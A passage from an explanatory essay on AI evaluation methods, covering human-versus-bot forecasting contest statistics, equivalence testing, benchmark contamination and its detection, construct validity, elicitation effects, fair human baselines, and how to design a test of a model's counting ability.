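| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6.0 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer result with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. For a gap of 0.26 points, that p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, which gives the interval in the last row.

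The bots' improvement is well established. Their score rose by almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, and this increase is about four times its standard error. Metaculus published the spring results in September, so Good Judgment was describing earlier results when it wrote in July that professionals led every Metaculus contest "by a large margin".

Individual professionals kept more of their lead. In spring, nine of the ten beat every bot, and in summer, four did. Luck alone would probably put one or two of the 274 summer bots at the top, so the professionals' sweep of the first four places is notable. But the professionals could see one another's forecasts in spring. If they could in summer too, their scores weren't independent, and the four good results are weaker evidence than they seem. The team result was also close only for the best bots. A team of all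 274 scored −12.08 against the professionals.

Some of the progress comes from letting models reason for longer. In spring, Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed mainly in how much the model reasoned, and in every pair the bot that reasoned more did better. GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 points a question against the other bots at high reasoning effort, compared with 4.6 at the standard setting. Both bots used the same model, so a larger training run can't explain that gap.

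The Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions a season, gives looser evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people came first and second in spring 2026 and an AI from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20, with the summer Cup still running, a bot called laertes was in first place and AIs held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, but he is cautious about such results and compares them to exhibition matches.

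De Neufville also notes that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis, so part of the human forecasters' accuracy in these contests may come from AI.

### When a missing difference means equality

The summer p-value of 0.935 means that if the two teams were equally good, a gap of at least 0.26 points would appear 93.5% of the time. It is not the probability that they are equally good. The summer data are compatible with a lead of about six points for either side. The spring contest had a much lower p-value but a narrower interval, so it is better evidence that the teams are close.

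To show equality, researchers have to decide beforehand the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then get an interval that fits entirely inside that margin. The spring interval fits inside a margin of five points but not three, and the summer interval fits inside neither. Five points is the difference between giving the actual outcome a probability of 70% and giving it about 67%, which many users would ignore.

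Suppose the two teams really are equal and the researchers want an 80% chance of showing it, using the standard test at the 5% level. They need about

$$n = \frac{8.6\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

questions, where $\Delta$ is the margin and $\sigma$ is how much the score varies from question to question. In the spring contest, $\sigma$ was about 18 points. A margin of five points would then need about 110 questions, a margin of two about 700, and a margin of one about 2,800. Metaculus had 99.

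ForecastBench has scored models on plenty of questions, but it has scored people on too few to compare the two precisely. On market questions, Cassi's average adjusted score was −0.0220 and the superforecasters' was −0.0173, where lower is better. Dominus's intervals imply a standard error of about 0.009 for each score, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.029 in Cassi's favor to 0.020 against it. A deficit of 0.020 would be larger than the superforecasters' entire advantage over the market.

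Even if testing on more questions established the accuracy of Cassi's system exactly, the 57 human answers would still leave an uncertainty of 0.017 in either direction. To show equality within 0.01, the institute would need about 360 resolved market questions with human forecasts.

### New human forecasts and untested questions

The institute promised a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026, and Harford wrote in October that it was gathering more human forecasts. It had published no results by early December. Once the forecasts are collected, the dataset questions should resolve fairly soon, but the market questions could take years. Two years after the first round, 33 of its 90 market questions still had no outcome. Good Judgment would prefer a continuing contest in which people and models update their forecasts and decision-makers choose the topics.

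Nearly all of these comparisons use forecasts of how likely an event is. Decision-makers more often want a conditional forecast, which estimates how likely an event would be if something else happened first. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier, the institute found that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The AIs seemed to misunderstand the conditional questions. The experts Alexander spoke to thought that AIs were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasting, but expected gradual improvement. The institute is working on a new test, with results due in a few months.

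Scores for conditional questions also accumulate slowly, because a forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. If each condition has a 20% chance, researchers can score about one question in five. To score the 700 questions that the two-point margin required, they would have to write about 3,500.

Even a perfect conditional forecast may not show a decision-maker what an action would cause. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be good or bad before an election. The opposition wins 80% of the time if the economy is bad and 20% of the time if it is good. Whoever wins, a bad economy stays bad the next year 70% of the time and a good one turns bad 20% of the time. The chance of a bad economy next year is then 60% if the opposition wins and 30% if it loses, although the election result has no effect on the economy.

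A forecaster can correct for this by also asking about the state of the economy before the election, and about any other common causes. The number of forecasts soon becomes impractical for people, though manageable for a model, because ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations. To check the answers, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. They can't rerun real events this way, but skill at forecasting a game may not carry over to elections.

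Both people and models seem to be weak at forecasting AI itself. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year, and it did. Repeated misses in the same direction suggest a bias, though a single miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty.

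## How to test a claimed ability

A test score is evidence of an ability only if several assumptions hold. Suppose a model answers 95% of a set of counting questions correctly and its developer concludes that it can count. The developer is assuming that the scoring program recognized the right answers, that the model worked them out instead of remembering them, that the questions required counting, and that they resemble the other things people will ask it to count. If the model scored low and the developer concluded that it can't count, the developer would be assuming that it understood the request, had enough space to work out the answer, and could write the answer in the required form.

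Psychologists distinguish competence from performance. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines competence as the capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, and performance as how well behavior actually meets that standard. A program with a huge table of memorized sums would pass many addition tests without being competent at addition, because it would fail on any sum missing from the table. A competent system can also perform badly. In 2022, Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that had learned a general method for a kind of arithmetic but still did badly on new problems until further training removed the answers it had memorized.

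Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers use the distinction to discount models' successes but rarely to excuse their failures. That seems fair, though an appeal to "ideal conditions" could excuse almost any failure. Someone who blames a failure on the conditions should be able to name the obstacle, remove it and show that the model then succeeds.

### The wording of the claim

A claim should state which inputs it covers, how long they can be and whether the model may use tools. A dispute over the Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows why these details matter. The puzzle is to move a stack of $n$ disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least $2^n-1$ moves. Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked reasoning models to write out every move and found that they began to fail at 7 or 8 disks, which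 take at least 127 and 255 moves.

Critics suspected that the models were running out of space for their answers. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked several leading models for a program that prints the moves. In this preliminary test, they were nearly always right with 15 disks, a puzzle that takes 32,767 moves, and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. The Apple researchers answered that the failures came well within the models' limits. With 8 disks, the first mistake typically came at around move 40. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) then had Gemini 2.5 Pro give only a few moves at a time, so no single answer was long. The model still began to struggle at about 8 disks.

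These results are compatible. The models could write a textbook program but couldn't reliably carry out hundreds of moves themselves, and "can solve the Tower of Hanoi" could refer to either ability.

The critics were clearly right about another of Apple's puzzles, in which pairs of people cross a river under certain restrictions. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs, but the test included such cases. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat that holds four. It had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat that holds three, so the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty.

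### Whether the questions measure the ability

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review the construct validity of 445 language model benchmarks. They treat a benchmark as a chain from a phenomenon, such as reasoning, to a task, a way of scoring and finally a claim. Of the benchmarks, 78% defined their phenomenon, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, 53% came with evidence of their validity, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. The percentages are rough, since reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them judged the same paper.

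Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, to show how to check each part of the chain. Its creators presented it as a test of informal reasoning, but solving the problems also takes reading comprehension and arithmetic. A model that reasons well but multiplies badly would get a low score. The creators gave their own model a calculator to correct for this, but if other teams don't do the same, their scores aren't comparable. Bean and colleagues would make the correction part of the test by letting the model answer with a formula, which the scoring program would then calculate. They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school math but a weaker test of logical reasoning.

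The choice of questions can also limit what a score means. The AIME competition bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A high score there wouldn't predict how well a model handles awkward numbers. At least 27% of the benchmarks relied to some extent on questions that were easy to obtain.

A letter-string analogy test with a reordered alphabet may also measure counting, and a forecasting score may mostly reflect the market price given in the prompt. Bean and colleagues recommend separate tests for the other skills a task requires.

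### Contamination and the limits of detection

Contamination means that test questions or answers appear in the training text. Developers usually look for it by searching for matching strings. For GPT-3, OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words. This method misses reworded questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for these in all the later training data and 1% of the pretraining text of Olmo 3, an open model. They found at least one equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these equivalents.

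The definition of an equivalent is broad. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and an ordinary documented function that does this counts as a match. A programmer who learned the technique from such an example would have acquired a skill, not cheated.

A more worrying result comes from MuSR, a set of reasoning problems. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the problems. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points both on that half and on the other half, which the model had not seen. It didn't rise on a related set of detective puzzles, which suggests that the model learned something specific to MuSR, but this evidence is weak because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on those puzzles before and after training.

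They also mixed rewritten problems into other training text at a rate of 4 in 10,000, their estimate of how often equivalents occur naturally. Scores on unseen MuSR problems rose by 10 to 11 points. This shows that contamination at that rate can raise scores, but they had found no equivalents of MuSR problems in Olmo 3's data, so it doesn't show that any existing model's MuSR score is inflated.

Outsiders who can't search the training text have to look for signs in the model's behavior that it trained on the test. A model tends to give higher probability to text it has trained on. The signal from one question is usually too weak, so detectors add up the signals from a whole test. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tried three detectors on 25 models, in cases where the detectors' answers could be checked. They were right in 201 of 335 checks,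 or 60%. The detector that worked best on small tests needs a comparison set of similar questions that the model has definitely not seen. If the two sets differ in style, it can wrongly indicate that the model trained on the test. Another detector gave high scores both to text the models had trained on and to held-out text from the same source.

A negative result is hard to interpret because the detector may simply be too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a rough formula for the smallest contaminated share that a detector will catch 80% of the time, if it raises a false alarm 5% of the time:

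$$\alpha_{\min} \approx \frac{2.49}{e\sqrt{m}}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of questions, and $e$ is the gap between the detector's average scores for seen and unseen questions, in standard deviations. With 1,000 questions and a gap of half a standard deviation, $\alpha_{\min}$ is 16%, so a detector could easily miss 100 leaked questions. Shihab and colleagues found that the formula was unreliable when the number of questions it required was small, so they recommend simulating the planned check instead.

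Detection methods that are good at finding exact copies do worse on paraphrases, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) points out that reasoning models may have trained on long worked solutions that developers don't release, so a detector has only the question and the final answer to work with. Where possible, writing new questions after the model's training has ended is better than trying to prove that old ones are uncontaminated.

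### The same problem with different numbers

New questions can still resemble old ones, so it helps to test several versions of one problem. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) used a family puzzle they call "Alice in Wonderland". If Alice has three brothers and six sisters, how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is seven, because Alice is also his sister. The researchers made four versions that differed only in the numbers, none larger than 7, and tested each version at least 30 times with each type of prompt.

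GPT-4 was right 48% of the time on average, but it was almost always right on one version and almost always wrong on another. With 60 trials, a true rate of 48% would normally give a result between 35% and 61%, so luck can't explain the difference. Someone who saw only the average might think the model could apply the method but made mistakes half the time. Taking the most common of several answers wouldn't have corrected the errors, because the most common answer was wrong on the versions where models did poorly.

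The researchers also checked whether the models could do the steps separately. They kept the first sentence and asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. Models that had failed the original puzzle did well on these questions, and the large differences between versions mostly disappeared. The total number of girls is also the answer to the original puzzle, so the models could parse the sentence, include Alice and do the addition. They couldn't reliably identify her brother's sisters as those same girls.

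Changing the numbers isn't enough to rule out a learned template. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out about a month after the puzzle became public, solved all four versions but did badly on a similar, still unpublished puzzle about Alice and Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original had leaked into its training data. To show this could happen, they trained a small Llama model on examples of the original puzzle. Its answers went from almost all wrong to almost all right on most versions, but it still failed the Alice and Bob puzzle. The experiment makes a leak plausible, but there was little time for one, and the new puzzle may just have been harder.

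Early reasoning models did better on average but were still inconsistent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97% on a set of competition math problems and 59% on a version of the Alice puzzle about friends. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-preview varied much less. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, but the method still applies. Its main weakness here is that each puzzle had only four to six versions.

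### Prompts, answer formats and token limits

Elicitation means setting up a test so that a model can show what it can do. The answer format is one of the easiest things to get wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a base model may be unable to answer in the required format when asked about a character's mistaken belief, yet still give the right ending of the story a higher probability than the wrong one.

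Such obstacles matter for claims of emergence because they seem to hold back small models most. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On the digit matrices that Webb and colleagues had used to study analogy, the models either wrote the missing digits or chose among listed answers. A model's choice was the answer to which it gave the highest probability. Models did better when choosing, and small models gained more. The ability would therefore seem to appear at a larger model size in a test that used only written answers than in a multiple-choice test.

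Guessing may explain part of that advantage. A model that hasn't learned the rule will still pick the right option sometimes, but it will almost never write the right digits. Hu and Frank's grammar test avoids this problem. They either asked models which of two sentences was more grammatical or checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability, and a guess is right half the time with both methods. The gap between methods was again smaller in larger models, but the trend was only just significant (p = 0.046), and the gap changed little with size in two of the model families. The effect is probably real, but how large it is remains uncertain.

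A token limit can also hide an ability. For *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute raised the limits to between ten and a thousand times their usual level. Scores rose substantially on tests of hacking, research mathematics, expert knowledge and command-line work. Newer models usually reached higher scores when the limits were high, so a test with a low fixed limit may increasingly understate progress. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting scores at a range of limits.

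Their method would give models too much help on some tests. Models could submit up to 999 answers to each task, and in one condition they found out after each answer whether it was right. That makes sense for tasks like hacking, where an attacker can see whether an attempt has worked. But on a counting test with answers from 1 to 50, a model could find the right number by trying them all.

### Comparing models with people

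A fair comparison gives people and models equally clear instructions and similar practice. Millière and Rathkopf describe a case in which this changed the result. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with nested clauses, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty." But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given only the test sentences. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than those the people were tested on.

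*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving models and people the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools, and recruiting a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The results with the shuffled alphabet showed that the choice of people matters.

Small details of the procedure can determine whether people or models score higher. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions about images to 153 people and 20 models. People who saw each image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question were right 67% of the time, and 13 models scored higher. When people read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they were right 81% of the time, and only 6 models scored higher. Most published benchmarks don't include these details about human testing. Of 101 that Kang and colleagues checked, 52 gave no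 human score, and only one mentioned a time limit.

People and a model can be given the same questions without having equal access to the evidence. On a test of finding small details in large images, the published human accuracy was 99%. Kang and colleagues measured at most 61%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two options. They think many of the details were too small to see on their participants' screens. If so, a model that beat those people would have shown only that it had a better view of the images.

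### A test for counting to 50

Suppose someone claims that a model can count lists of up to 50 items. A testable version would be that the model gives the exact number of items in a comma-separated list at least 95% of the time when it can reason but not use code. This should hold for several kinds of item and for short, medium and long lists.

The number of lists needed follows from a simple rule. If a model's true error rate is $p$, it gets through $n$ independent trials without an error with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

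$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a model makes no errors in 60 trials, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is at most 5%. After only 10 trials without an error, that upper limit is 26%.

Sixty lists spread evenly over lengths from 1 to 50 would not be enough to test the claim that a model can count to 50. A model that always failed on lists of 49 and 50 items would be wrong only 4% of the time overall, and would have a 9% chance of a perfect result. The test should therefore examine the long lists separately. It could use four kinds of item: common words, random strings, three-digit numbers and a single repeated letter.

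| List length | Lists at each length, per kind of item | Lists per kind of item | Total lists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–20 | 3 | 60 | 240 |
| 21–40 | 3 | 60 | 240 |
| 41–50 | 6 | 60 | 240 |

This makes 12 groups of 60 lists, or 720 in all. Covering every length matters because some models fail at particular lengths. A model that was right on 5% of its lists of 11 words would get all three lists of that length right only about once in 8,000 tests.

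In a counting test, a program should generate the lists after the model's training has ended, so that the model can't have memorized the answers. The program should also vary the length of the words and strings, because otherwise the model could estimate the count from the length of the prompt. Items that repeat a single letter don't allow this, which is one reason to report results for each kind of item separately.

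The testers should fix the scoring rules before they see any answers. They might accept the last number in the reply, in digits or words, and count everything else as wrong. They should report separately how many replies contained no number, because a model can count well and still not follow the required format. They should choose the prompt and reasoning settings using lists that are not in the test. A model with a 5% error rate has about a 5% chance of getting all 60 lists right. If the testers tried ten prompts, each on 60 new lists, and reported only the best result, the chance of reporting a perfect score would rise to 38%.

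Requiring a perfect result in all 12 groups is harsh, because a model with an error rate of only 0.5% would pass just 3% of the time. With 124 lists in each group, the testers could allow two errors per group and still show that the error rate is at most 5%. The same model would then pass 74% of the time, and the test would need 1,488 lists, which is still manageable. The testers don't need to correct for having 12 groups, because the model has to pass them all. If its error rate is above 5% in even one group, it has less than a 5% chance of passing that group, and so of passing the test.

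If the model fails, simpler tasks can help show why. The testers could ask it to copy the list, or to count a list whose items are already numbered. A model that can't copy 50 random strings accurately may be losing its place before it starts to count.

### What a claim of sudden emergence adds

To claim that an ability emerges suddenly, researchers must also show that smaller models lack it. If a small model gets none of 60 questions right, its true success rate could still be as high as 5%, and lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 failures without a success. Researchers should also test the small models in an easier answer format, in case they have the ability but can't produce answers in the original format.

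Testing eight models that differ only in size, doubling from 100 million to 12.8 billion parameters, would locate a jump in performance to within a factor of two in size. Small models need careful tuning, but each attempt takes little computing. According to Lourie and colleagues, a model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on a single graphics processor.

Training runs differ by chance, so even five at each size may be too few. If all five fail, a new run at that size could still have up to a 45% chance of success. If twenty fail, that limit drops to 14%. Twenty runs at each of the eight sizes would total 160, which is realistic for small models but far too expensive at the frontier, so claims about the largest models will usually rest on weaker evidence.

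Before testing the large model, researchers should name the task and the scoring method, extend a smooth curve from the small models' scores, and forecast a range for the large model's score. A score above that range would be evidence that the small models didn't predict the ability. The researchers must also list every task they plan to check, because with 100 tasks and 95% ranges, about five scores would fall outside their ranges by chance even if every curve was right. A second training run of the large model would help show which jumps were real.
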